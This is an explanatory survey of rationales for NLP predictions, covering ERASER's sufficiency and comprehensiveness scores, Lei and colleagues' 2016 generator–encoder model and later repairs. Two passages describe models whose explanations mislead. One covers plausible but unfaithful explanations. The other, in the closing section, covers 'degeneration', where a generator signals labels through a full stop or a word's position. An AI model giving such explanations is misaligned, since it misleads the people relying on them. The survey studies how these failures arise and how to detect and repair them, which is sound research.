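# Extractive and abstractive rationales for text predictions, and the limits of explaining one input at a time

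## Before 2016: what a rationale is, and two ways to give one

In natural language processing, a rationale is a short text offered as the reason for a model's prediction about another text. The prediction is usually a label. A sentiment classifier, for instance, labels a film review "positive" or "negative" and gives a probability for each. Most classifiers since the mid-2010s have been neural networks, and a reader can't tell from their numerical parameters why one review was labeled positive and another negative. Rationales are an attempt to explain this in words.

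*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a review by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), illustrates two ways of giving a reason with a classifier that labels the sentence "the movie is fantastic" positive. An extractive rationale consists only of words selected from the input, here the single word "fantastic". An abstractive rationale is newly written, and might state that "fantastic" is a very positive word and that nothing in the sentence negates it. Sun and colleagues prefer an abstractive rationale in cases like this because the highlighted word does not explain why it was the right word to pick. That criticism seems a little harsh, since any English speaker knows what "fantastic" means. It has more force when the reason is not in the input at all.

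### Extracts and abstracts

The terms "extractive" and "abstractive" come from text summarisation. Radev, Hovy and McKeown (2002), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Summarization*, defined extracts as summaries that reuse portions of the input verbatim, and abstracts as summaries that express the extracted content in new words. True abstraction, in their account, also required the summariser to recognise that several passages together amount to something the source never states, and to replace those passages with it. To do this, a program needs knowledge from outside the text. No large store of such knowledge existed in 2002, so abstractive summarisation was still at the proof-of-concept stage and most systems copied sentences from the source.

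Research on rationales borrowed the terms "extractive" and "abstractive" from summarisation, then developed in much the same way. Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, surveyed work from 2007 to early 2022 and found more papers on extractive rationales than on abstractive ones. They explain this by analogy with summarisation, where writing new prose requires a reliable text generator, and reliable generators came late. Some rationale research also reuses summarisation models. The explanation model in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020), for example, is a news summariser further trained on fact-checking material.

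The analogy with summarisation is limited because a rationale, unlike a summary, must account for a prediction as well as be true to its source. A good summary of a review may leave out the words that influenced the classifier's prediction. Gurrapu and colleagues therefore recommend summarisation as an inspiration, but warn that its methods would not give reliable explanations if copied unchanged.

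Unlike an extract, an abstractive rationale can state facts that are missing from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, give an example from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, supports a second sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the second sentence is "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the label is "contradiction". An extract can pick out "track" and "yard", but it can't explain that they clash because race tracks are not usually in people's yards, since neither sentence contains that fact.

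Absences are even harder to capture in an extractive rationale. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss online comments labeled "no personal attack". The label is justified because the comment contains nothing offensive, but nobody can highlight an absence. "The movie is fantastic" has the same problem, since half of its abstractive rationale is that nothing negates "fantastic".

Extractive rationales are narrow, but they can be checked against the input. Anyone can confirm that the words occur there. One can also rerun the classifier on those words alone, or on the text without them, and compare the results. Newly written prose does not allow that test because it was never part of the input. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, a survey of rationales for text classification, report that models sometimes write false or irrelevant rationales, and that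 even a well-written one may not reflect how the classifier reached its label.

The two forms have other widely used names. Wiegreffe and Marasović call them "highlights" and "free-text explanations", and cite an objection that the word "rationale" suggests a human-like intent behind the selection. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Jingyi Sun calls them "highlight explanations" and "natural language explanations", and adds chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before its answer, as a third form.

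### Judging a rationale

A rationale is sufficient when it alone leads to nearly the same prediction as the full input. If a classifier still predicts "positive" with about the same probability when given only the word "fantastic", that word is a sufficient rationale. A rationale is comprehensive when the rest of the text holds no adequate evidence for the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate this with a negative review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer is "not going to waste any more words on it". The words "extraordinarily horrendous" are sufficient but not comprehensive, because the remark about wasted words still shows that the review is negative. Adding that remark makes the rationale comprehensive, since the remaining text doesn't indicate any label.

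DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, turned both properties into numbers. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted label $j$ on input $x$, write $r$ for the rationale, and $x \backslash r$ for the input with the rationale deleted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \backslash r)_j$$

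$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a classifier gives the review of the horrendous film a 0.98 probability of "negative", still gives 0.90 after someone deletes "extraordinarily horrendous", and gives 0.97 on those two words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.08, which is poor, and sufficiency is 0.01, which is very good. Sufficiency is easy to misread because a high score means that the rationale is insufficient. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the rationale was deleted, which is a reason to doubt the rationale.

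The whole review would satisfy both properties, so Sun and colleagues also ask for compactness, meaning few words in consecutive runs. Wiegreffe and Marasović doubt that a valid reason has to be comprehensive. If "great" occurs twice in a review and the rationale marks one occurrence, that is a fair justification of a positive label. But deleting the marked word doesn't show whether the model used it, because the other "great" is still there. In their view, the purpose of comprehensiveness is to make this test possible.

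A rationale can also be described as faithful or plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and a plausible one as one that convinces people. For example, if most training reviews containing the word "movie" were positive, a classifier might learn to rely on that word. The rationale "fantastic" for its prediction on "the movie is fantastic" would then be plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier relied on "movie", which would be an implausible rationale.

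Jacovi and Goldberg give a more realistic case, a system with a separate component trained on human examples to write explanations. The component learns what people find reasonable to write, but nothing in its training ties the text to the system's decision. They worry that a judge who sees a convincing explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend will mistake it for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, worse than one that looks odd. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

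Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human judgement measures plausibility. Deletion tests like the two formulas above offer a partial measure of faithfulness, and their results do not always match human judgement. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of scoring words by importance on film reviews. One used attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to an internal summary of the text. The other, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input. The attention scores agreed better with human marks (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 would be perfect), but removing LIME's top words affected the classifier more (a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129).

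Explanations also differ in scope. An instance-level, or local, explanation accounts for the output on one input, for example that a review was classified as positive because of the word "fantastic". A model-level, or global, explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs, for example that the classifier gives a positive label to nearly any review with a strong word of praise and no "not" close by. This description also covers reviews not yet written. Rationales are instance-level by construction, as Gurrapu and colleagues note, and Sun and colleagues hold that neither extractive nor abstractive rationales can provide higher-level explanations.

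### Rationales as training data

Rationales were first used in the field to train better classifiers from fewer labelled examples, rather than to explain predictions. This was the aim of Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. A review has hundreds of words and a single label, so a learning algorithm needs many reviews to work out which words were responsible for the label. The person who assigned the label already knows, so Zaidan et al. asked that person to mark the relevant passages while reading.

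They used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Annotators were asked to highlight words and phrases that would show someone why to see the film or avoid it, marking enough to be convincing without trying to find every such passage. Sample rationales included the positive "the romance was enchanting" and the negative "A woman in peril. A confrontation. An explosion. The end. Yawn. Yawn. Yawn." One of the researchers marked up 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine passages per review.

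The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It assigns a weight to each word in its vocabulary and adds up the weights of the words present, and the sign of the total decides the label. To bring in the rationales, Zaidan and colleagues made contrast documents, each a copy of a review with one highlighted passage deleted. For a positive review they then added the constraint

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

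where $w$ holds the word weights, $x$ is the review, $v$ is the contrast document and $\mu$ is a margin. In plain terms, the classifier should be less sure that a review is positive once a passage that a person found convincing is missing. For negative reviews the sign flips, and the training procedure tolerates violations at a cost. DeYoung and colleagues later took the contrast document over for their comprehensiveness score, so a device for training classifiers became a way to test explanations.

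Adding rationales to 1,600 training reviews raised accuracy on 200 unseen reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Adding them to only half of the training reviews gave most of the same gain (91.7%). Three of the four timed annotators took roughly twice as long to label a review and mark its rationales as to label it alone, and the fourth took over four times as long.

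The same study provides early evidence of how far people agree about reasons. For each annotator, between 76% and 91% of the marked passages overlapped with a passage that at least one other annotator had marked. Between two annotators the figure could be as low as 40%, partly because some people marked twice as much as others. In a few cases, annotators marked the same passage as support for opposite labels, such as "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A human rationale is therefore one reasonable selection among several, which matters when grading a machine's selection against it. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, built this variability into the learning method with a probabilistic model of how an annotator picks passages.

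These classifiers output a label without a reason. The rationales in their training data explained the labels people had assigned, not the classifiers' own predictions. Gurrapu and colleagues remark that explainability was not the core objective in 2007, and Mendez Guzman and colleagues find that the pre-2016 articles in their survey are about annotated datasets and learning from them. This changed in 2016, when Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained a model to select the words that suffice for its own prediction.

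### Evidence and explanation

One of the 2007 experiments is a reason for caution about using human highlights as an answer key for models' rationales. When Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted passages from the training reviews, the resulting classifier did much worse, but when they kept only those passages, it did worse still. Some of the second loss may come from training on fragments and testing on whole reviews, but the unmarked text evidently contains a good deal that a classifier can use and that the annotator did not count as a reason.

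Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) distinguish evidence from explanations in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*. They define evidence as information that lets a user quickly verify that a prediction is correct. It depends on the task rather than the model, so it can be compared with what people mark. An explanation gives the reasons behind a particular model's prediction, and no human-made answer key for it exists. Their example is a one-line negative review, "A horror movie that lacks cohesion". Horror films tend to get lower ratings than other films, so the token "horror" predicts a negative label, and a classifier may well rely on it. No expert would mark "horror" as evidence that the review is negative; they would mark "lacks cohesion".

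The link between "horror" and bad reviews is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the data but is not a reason for the label. If the classifier relies on it, the rationale "lacks cohesion" will score well against human marks but hide the fault. A developer needs to see the rationale "horror", even though it will score badly, because the classifier is likely to underrate other good horror films.

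Pruthi and colleagues chose to look for evidence. They trained one network both to classify film reviews and to mark the supporting words, using 1,200 of the reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. Measured against the human marks, its selections reached an F1 score (which combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that are marked) of about 46 out of 100, compared with about 28 for words selected by attention weights without this training. The system could also mark evidence for either label. In the same review, it would select praise to support "positive" and criticism to support "negative", although the classifier had chosen only one of them. This is useful for checking a doubtful prediction, but good evidence for the label that the classifier rejected cannot be the reason for its decision.

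## 2016: learning to select the words that suffice for a prediction

Zaidan and colleagues needed people to mark passages in the training reviews, and their classifier did not output reasons for its predictions. The model in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trains on texts and labels alone and returns a few words of the input as the reason for each prediction.

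The model has two neural networks. The generator reads the whole text and selects some of its words. The encoder (later papers call it the predictor) receives only those words and predicts the label from them. Nobody has to specify which words count as good reasons, because a poor selection leads to a poor prediction. If the generator passes on "poured into a glass", the encoder can't predict how many stars a reviewer gave a beer for its appearance. If it passes on "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the encoder probably can. The second phrase is from Lei and colleagues' example, a review with five stars for appearance.

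Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point to a forerunner of this idea from 2008, when Ivan Titov and Ryan McDonald trained a classifier together with a random selection of text fragments. Titov and McDonald wanted to summarise opinions, not to explain a classifier's predictions.

### The generator and the encoder

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$ for the words of the input. The generator gives each word a binary mark $z_t$, which is 1 if the word is in the rationale and 0 if it is not. It does this by computing a probability for each mark and then drawing the mark at random. In the simpler of two versions, the draws are independent of one another given the text:

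$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(z_t \mid x)$$

The probabilities come from a pair of recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry along a numerical summary of what they have read so far. One runs from left to right and the other from right to left. At word $t$ the generator joins their two summaries, $\overrightarrow{h}_t$ and $\overleftarrow{h}_t$, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

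$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(W[\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t] + b\right)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the summaries cover the text on both sides of a word, "nice" can have a high probability in a sentence about foam and a low one in a sentence about the bartender.

Independent draws are awkward for phrases. If "ruby" and "red-amber" each have a probability of 0.5, the generator will pick exactly one of them half the time and cut the phrase in two. It also can't avoid selecting a word that it has already selected elsewhere. Lei and colleagues therefore built a recurrent version, in which each probability also depends on the marks drawn so far:

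$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

An extra recurrent layer tracks which earlier words the generator has selected, so the generator can make selecting "red-amber" almost certain if it has already selected "ruby" and almost impossible if it hasn't.

The encoder, also a recurrent network, reads the selected words and converts its final summary into a prediction, which for beer reviews is a rating between 0 and 1. A common way to hide the other words is to multiply each word's vector by its mark, which turns an unselected word into a row of zeros. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, still use this arrangement, but with much larger pretrained networks in both roles, and apply it to images as well as text.

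The method is attractive because it guarantees that an unselected word cannot contribute to the encoder's prediction, since the encoder never receives it. Attention weights and LIME offer no such guarantee because they apply to a classifier that has read the whole text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this property "certification of exclusion".

But this guarantee applies only to the encoder. The generator has read the whole text, and nothing explains why it selected the words it did. It might detect a positive review from words that it then leaves out, and pass on something else that the encoder has learned to associate with a positive label. Liu and colleagues show a beer review for which a model of the 2016 type predicted the right label from a rationale that was just a full stop. This is one of several failures that later researchers worked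 on.

### What a selection costs

Training adjusts both networks to lower a cost with two parts. One part is the squared error of the prediction,

$$\mathcal{L}(z, x, y) = \lVert \text{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert_2^2$$

where $\text{enc}(z, x)$ is the encoder's prediction from the selected words and $y$ is the true rating. Lei and colleagues rescaled the ratings from 0–5 stars to 0–1, so an error of half a star is 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the cost.

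This formula differs slightly from the usual definition of sufficiency because it compares the prediction with the reviewer's rating, not with the model's prediction from the full text. During joint training, the encoder is trained on a full text only if the generator selects every word. A rationale from this model is therefore sufficient in the sense that the encoder can recover the label from it. DeYoung and colleagues' later sufficiency score does not measure this.

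With the squared error alone, the generator could simply select the entire review. The other part of the cost is a penalty that discourages this:

$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert$ is the number of selected words. The sum counts transitions, the places where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the penalty for each selected word and each transition. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and always set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$.

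Take $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$. Three adjacent words in the middle of a sentence have one transition where the run begins and one where it ends, so they cost

$$3 \times 0.0003 + 2 \times 0.0006 = 0.0021$$

Three scattered words have two transitions each, six in all, and cost

$$3 \times 0.0003 + 6 \times 0.0006 = 0.0045$$

That is more than twice as much for the same number of words. The penalties also favor filling small gaps. If one unselected word stands between two selected ones, selecting it adds 0.0003 to the total penalty but removes two transitions, which subtracts 0.0012. Filling a gap of up to three words lowers the total, and filling a gap of four leaves it unchanged. This is why such a model can select a whole phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" even if "a" contributes nothing to the prediction.

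The penalties are small compared with the losses from prediction errors. Our three adjacent words add about a fifth as much to the loss as a half-star error. Selecting all the words of an average beer review, which has about 145, would add 0.0435, slightly more than an error of one full star. An empty selection has no penalty, but the encoder would then have to predict the same rating for every review.

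Nothing in this objective rewards comprehensiveness, and the penalty, if anything, discourages it. In the review of the "extraordinarily horrendous" film, including the nine words "not going to waste any more words on it" would add 0.0039 to a film-rating model's penalty at the weights above. They would be worth selecting only if they reduced the squared error by more than that, and after "extraordinarily horrendous" there may be very little error left. Training therefore favors stopping at the first adequate piece of evidence.

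Getting rationales of a convenient length also takes trial and error, since $\lambda_1$ sets the penalty for each selected word, not the number of words the generator selects. Lei and colleagues tuned it until the rationales were "neither too long nor too short". Dai and Goebel note that this kind of penalty makes length harder to control, and they instead penalise the difference between the share of the text selected and a target share.

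### Learning from random selections

Because the generator draws its marks at random, the quantity to minimise is the expected cost, summed over the training set $D$:

$$\min_{\theta_e, \theta_g} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{gen}(x)}\left[\text{cost}(z, x, y)\right], \qquad \text{cost}(z,x,y) = \mathcal{L}(z,x,y) + \Omega(z)$$

where $\theta_e$ and $\theta_g$ are the parameters of the encoder and the generator. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which means working out how a small change in each parameter would change the cost, and then changing the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Two things get in the way here.

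One difficulty is the number of possible selections. A review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ of them, more than $10^{43}$, and computing the expected cost exactly would mean including them all. Drawing a single selection avoids this, but as Bastings and colleagues put it, gradients do not flow through discrete samples. A small change in the generator's parameters might raise a word's probability from 0.30 to 0.31, but the mark already drawn for that word is still 0 or 1, so the cost of that selection does not change and the gradient gives the generator no guidance.

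Lei and colleagues got round both difficulties with a standard identity. For a fixed selection $z$, the cost does not depend on the generator's parameters. Only the probability of drawing $z$ does. So

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_g} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\right] = \sum_z \text{cost}(z,x,y) \, \frac{\partial p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_g}$$

The derivative of a logarithm is $\partial \log p = \partial p / p$, so one can replace $\partial p$ by $p \, \partial \log p$:

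$$= \sum_z p(z \mid x) \, \text{cost}(z,x,y) \, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_g} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{gen}(x)}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y) \, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta_g}\right]$$

The result is again an average over selections drawn from the generator, so it can be estimated from a few samples. One draws a few selections, multiplies the cost of each by the gradient of that selection's log-probability, and takes the mean. The method belongs to a family known as REINFORCE, after an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning, where a program also learns from the results of its own random choices. The encoder is easier to train because, once a selection is fixed, the cost depends smoothly on the encoder's parameters, so ordinary gradients are enough.

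A case with a single word shows how the estimate behaves. Suppose that the generator has settled every mark in a review except the one for "watery", which it selects with probability 0.3. The total cost is 0.01 with the word and 0.05 without it, so the probability ought to rise. Let $a$ be the number that the logistic function turns into 0.3. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $a$ is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ if the draw selects the word, and $-0.3$ if it doesn't. The expected gradient is

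$$0.3 \times (0.01 \times 0.7) + 0.7 \times (0.05 \times (-0.3)) = -0.0084$$

Gradient descent moves against the sign of the gradient, so on average $a$ goes up, as it should. But individual samples can push it the wrong way. When the generator selects "watery", the sample gradient is $+0.007$, and the update makes the word less likely to be selected, even though selecting it was the right choice. Because the loss is always positive, every update makes the sampled selection less likely, and good selections gain probability only because bad ones are pushed down more.

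The method is known for this high variance. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from the cost before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.038, the expected cost in this example, the two sample gradients become $-0.0196$ and $-0.0036$. Both now have the right sign, and their average is still $-0.0084$. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques as a possible improvement to their method.

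A baseline does not show the generator which of the selected words improved the prediction. The cost is one number for the whole selection, so if the generator draws nine useful words and a useless one, and the prediction is good, all ten become more likely. Separating the useless word from the others takes many more draws. The generator and encoder also depend on each other, which Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem. The generator learns what to select from how well the encoder predicts, and the encoder learns to predict from the generator's selections, which are close to random at first.

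Lei and colleagues' learning curves for the smell aspect of beer reviews are consistent with this. Both versions of the generator selected mostly irrelevant words in the early passes through the data, but selected well after a few more. The recurrent version generally reached good selections sooner, though the two finished with similar results.

Many later researchers kept the design but replaced this way of training it. For example, *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the 2016 model to produce rationales in bulk, but trained it with the "Gumbel trick", with the stated aim of fast and stable convergence.

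The technique adds random noise to the generator's scores and replaces the hard choice between 0 and 1 with a smooth approximation, so that ordinary gradients can pass through. Dai and Goebel train their generators with a variant of it.

### The beer reviews

Testing whether the generator selects the right words requires texts in which those words are reasonably clear. Lei and colleagues used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and give an overall score. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) had collected 1,586,259 of these reviews, by 33,387 users, in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. A typical review covers the aspects in turn, with about a sentence on each, so one can check whether a rationale for the smell rating comes from the part about smell.

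McAuley and colleagues had also obtained labels for about 1,000 reviews, giving the aspect that each sentence discusses. They first used crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who agreed with the researchers' own labels in only about 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Working independently, these two reached a kappa of 0.93. These labels are much more reliable than the highlights in the 2007 film reviews, probably because it is easier to say what a sentence is about than which of its words are persuasive.

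Lei and colleagues used 994 of the labelled reviews as a test set. They did not use the sentence labels to train the model or to decide when to stop training.

People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell and looks too, and the average correlation between two ratings was 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the appearance rating fairly well from praise of the taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on a separate subset of reviews for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression that predicted, say, the appearance rating from the other four ratings, and kept the reviews with the largest errors, such as those of beers that looked good but tasted bad. They stopped adding reviews when the correlation in the subset began to rise sharply, which left 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. They dropped taste from the test because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 50%.

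They compared the generator with two other ways of picking words. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), from which they took the single words and word pairs with the highest weights. The other was a neural network with attention, from which they took the words with the highest attention weights. All the methods selected about the same amount of text, 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. The figures are percentages of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect:

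| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, independent | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, recurrent | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The recurrent generator beats attention by 7 to 16 points and the independent version by a small margin. Lei and colleagues quote only the appearance figures in their introduction, and these are the best of the three. On palate, one in five selected words came from the wrong part of the review. The SVM's scores for smell and palate are not much better than random selection would achieve if reviewers gave five topics equal space. That may be because an SVM gives "excellent" the same weight wherever it occurs, whereas the neural models can use the surrounding sentence.

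Bastings and colleagues later rebuilt the recurrent model and got nearly the same precision (94.8, 95.1 and 80.5), so the result does not depend on one implementation. When they replaced the random binary marks with variables that allow ordinary gradients, precision on palate rose to 89.8%. At least some of the errors on palate therefore seem to come from the training method rather than the reviews. Repeating the work from the original data is now harder because the reviews are no longer available, at BeerAdvocate's request, according to a notice on Stanford's *Web data* page.

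This kind of precision is a coarse measure. It counts any selected word in the right sentence as correct, so "the" in a sentence about foam counts as much as "creamy". It doesn't penalise a rationale for omitting relevant words. It also measures only whether the selected words are on topic, not whether they justify four stars or two.

Precision does not measure faithfulness either. Suppose Lei and colleagues had trained on all the reviews, and the model had learned to predict appearance from praise of the taste. The rationale "tastes wonderful" would then have been a true account of what the encoder used, much like the word "horror" in Pruthi and colleagues' example, but its precision would have been zero. Lei and colleagues made such words much less useful for prediction by choosing training reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Their test shows that the generator can find the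 relevant passage without help when that passage is the best available predictor. Most datasets lack the four other ratings needed to choose reviews this way.

### What selection does to accuracy

A rationale is of limited use if relying on it makes the predictions much worse. With the full text, Lei and colleagues' encoder had a mean squared error of 0.0087 over all aspects, or a typical error of just under half a star. An SVM trained on the same amount of data had a mean squared error of 0.0154. When Lei and colleagues trained the generator and encoder together and varied the penalties, the error came close to the full-text figure while the generator selected only a small part of each review.

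Long reviews are a favourable case because they contain much more text that is irrelevant to the rating than a short sentence does. Bastings and colleagues also tried a model of the 2016 type on single sentences from film reviews, with five classes from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the words selected, it classified 42.2% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 47.4% for a network that read every word.

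### Similar questions on AskUbuntu

Lei and colleagues' other experiment used questions from AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where many questions repeat earlier ones. There were no marked passages to compare the rationales with, so they judged the rationales by their usefulness. The task is to rank 20 candidate questions by similarity to a new one. The generator selects which words of each question the encoder receives, and the encoder turns them into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of similar questions together, using 16,000 pairs that users had identified as similar.

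A question consists of a title and a body, and the body is often full of irrelevant detail. If the generator works, a small selection should do better than the whole body and perhaps as well as the title, which is a summary written by the person asking. The measure is mean average precision (MAP), which is high when the truly similar questions are near the top of the ranking. Lei and colleagues give two runs for each version of the generator, one that selects roughly a tenth of the words and one chosen for its high score on the development set, the data used for tuning:

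| Input to the encoder | Share of words (%) | MAP, development | MAP, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 10.1 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Body | 89.9 | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent generator | 9.7 | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent generator | 19.7 | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Recurrent generator | 11.6 | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Recurrent generator | 32.8 | 56.5 | 55.6 |

Lei and colleagues write that the rationales reach a MAP of up to 56.5%, close to that of the titles. This is the development score, where the best rationales equal the titles. On the test set, the best run scores 55.6%, 2.6 points above the full body and 4.4 points below the title. The independent generator scores slightly below the full body on the test set when it selects 19.7% of the words.

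These results are weaker than those for beer. The generator had the title in its input and could have selected only the title, which would have given a better test score than anything it found. Still, the recurrent generator beat the full body with a ninth of the words, so it was discarding more noise than information. It also often sensibly selected error messages, which people rarely put in titles but which are a very good sign that two users have the same problem.

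### A new selection for each input

Lei and colleagues describe their rationales as "flexible explanations that may vary substantially" from one instance to another. They suggest that a simpler encoder could work better where good rationales follow a repeated pattern.

The flexibility comes from the loss function, which is a sum over training texts. Each term involves only one text, its label and the words selected from it, so no term compares the selections for different reviews. The generator uses the same parameters for every review, so it will often treat similar sentences similarly, but the loss function doesn't require this. The generator may select "creamy foam" in one review and skip the same words in another, where a different phrase was enough to predict the label.

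A reader who sees "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" next to a predicted five stars knows which words the encoder received. The rationale doesn't show whether the encoder rates all amber beers highly or only those described as pleasant, or what it would predict for a pale lager. To find out, one would have to run the model on reviews of pale lagers and read a new rationale for each. Any general rules the model has learned are in its parameters. The generator alone has over 300,000, and they are no easier to read than the parameters of the classifiers that rationales were supposed to explain. ConRAT, a later model designed with this limitation in mind, uses the same beer reviews but builds its explanations from concepts that many reviews share.

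## 2019 to 2025: how selected rationales go wrong, and the repairs

The 2016 method scores a selection by its length, its number of breaks and whether the encoder can predict the label from it. Many selections pass that test even though no reader would accept them as a reason. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers found several ways that training can produce such selections, often with little drop in the model's accuracy.

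### A full stop for "positive"

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the term "degeneration" for selections that signal the label through position, punctuation or some other trivial feature. In its example, a generator selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, so the encoder can predict the label from the selected word's position. The rationale is sufficient and as short as it can be, but it explains nothing. A generator that can infer the label from the whole review could also signal it by selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". This can happen because training rewards the generator and encoder for correct predictions, however they are produced.

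Yu and colleagues found a subtler case in beer reviews trimmed to the remarks on appearance. One positive review praised "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the 2016 model selected "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the color, so the generator could use some colors to signal a positive label and others a negative one. This is inferred from the selected words, and some colors may really go with higher ratings. But the model's accuracy was only 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier that read all the text, so whatever it had learned about colors did not generalize well to new reviews.

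Their repair adds a third network, the complement predictor, which predicts the label from the words that the generator left out. The generator then pays a penalty of

$$\max(\mathcal{L}_p - \mathcal{L}_c + h,\; 0)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the encoder's loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the complement predictor's loss and $h$ is a margin. Take $h = 0.5$ and an encoder loss of 0.2. If the rationale is a full stop, all the praise is still in the unselected text, the complement predictor may also reach a loss of 0.2, and the penalty is 0.5. If the rationale contains all the praise, the complement predictor can only guess between two labels. Its loss is then about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and the penalty falls to 0.01. The 2016 method trained for sufficiency alone, and this penalty adds comprehensiveness. Samuel Carton, Qiaozhu Mei and Paul Resnick had independently proposed a similar design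 in 2018, for finding personal attacks in social media posts.

Yu and colleagues tested the repair on full beer reviews, with about 20% of the words selected. Recall, the share of the human-marked words that the model selects, rose from 80.0% to 85.2%, while accuracy rose only from 83.9% to 84.3%. Stronger evidence of codes comes from a variant in which the generator first predicts the label and then uses it as an extra input when selecting words. On the appearance-only reviews, the encoder reached 87.0% accuracy with these rationales, but a classifier trained on the leftover words reached 85.8%, so the generator had left nearly all the evidence unselected. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy on the leftover words to 73.6% and accuracy on the rationales by 1.7 points.

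The ERASER benchmark's scores can detect a code after training, but the result depends on which model computes them. Sufficiency is the fall in the label's probability when the model gets only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is the fall when it gets the text without the rationale. Suppose the rationale for a positive review is a full stop. An encoder that has learned the code might give "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full stop but only 0.70 on the whole review, because it never saw whole reviews in training. Sufficiency is then −0.25, which looks excellent. An ordinary classifier trained on whole reviews might give 0.95 on the full text, 0.52 on the full stop and 0.95 on the rest. Its sufficiency of 0.43 and comprehensiveness of 0 are both very poor and so reveal the code, but this classifier did not make the prediction being explained.

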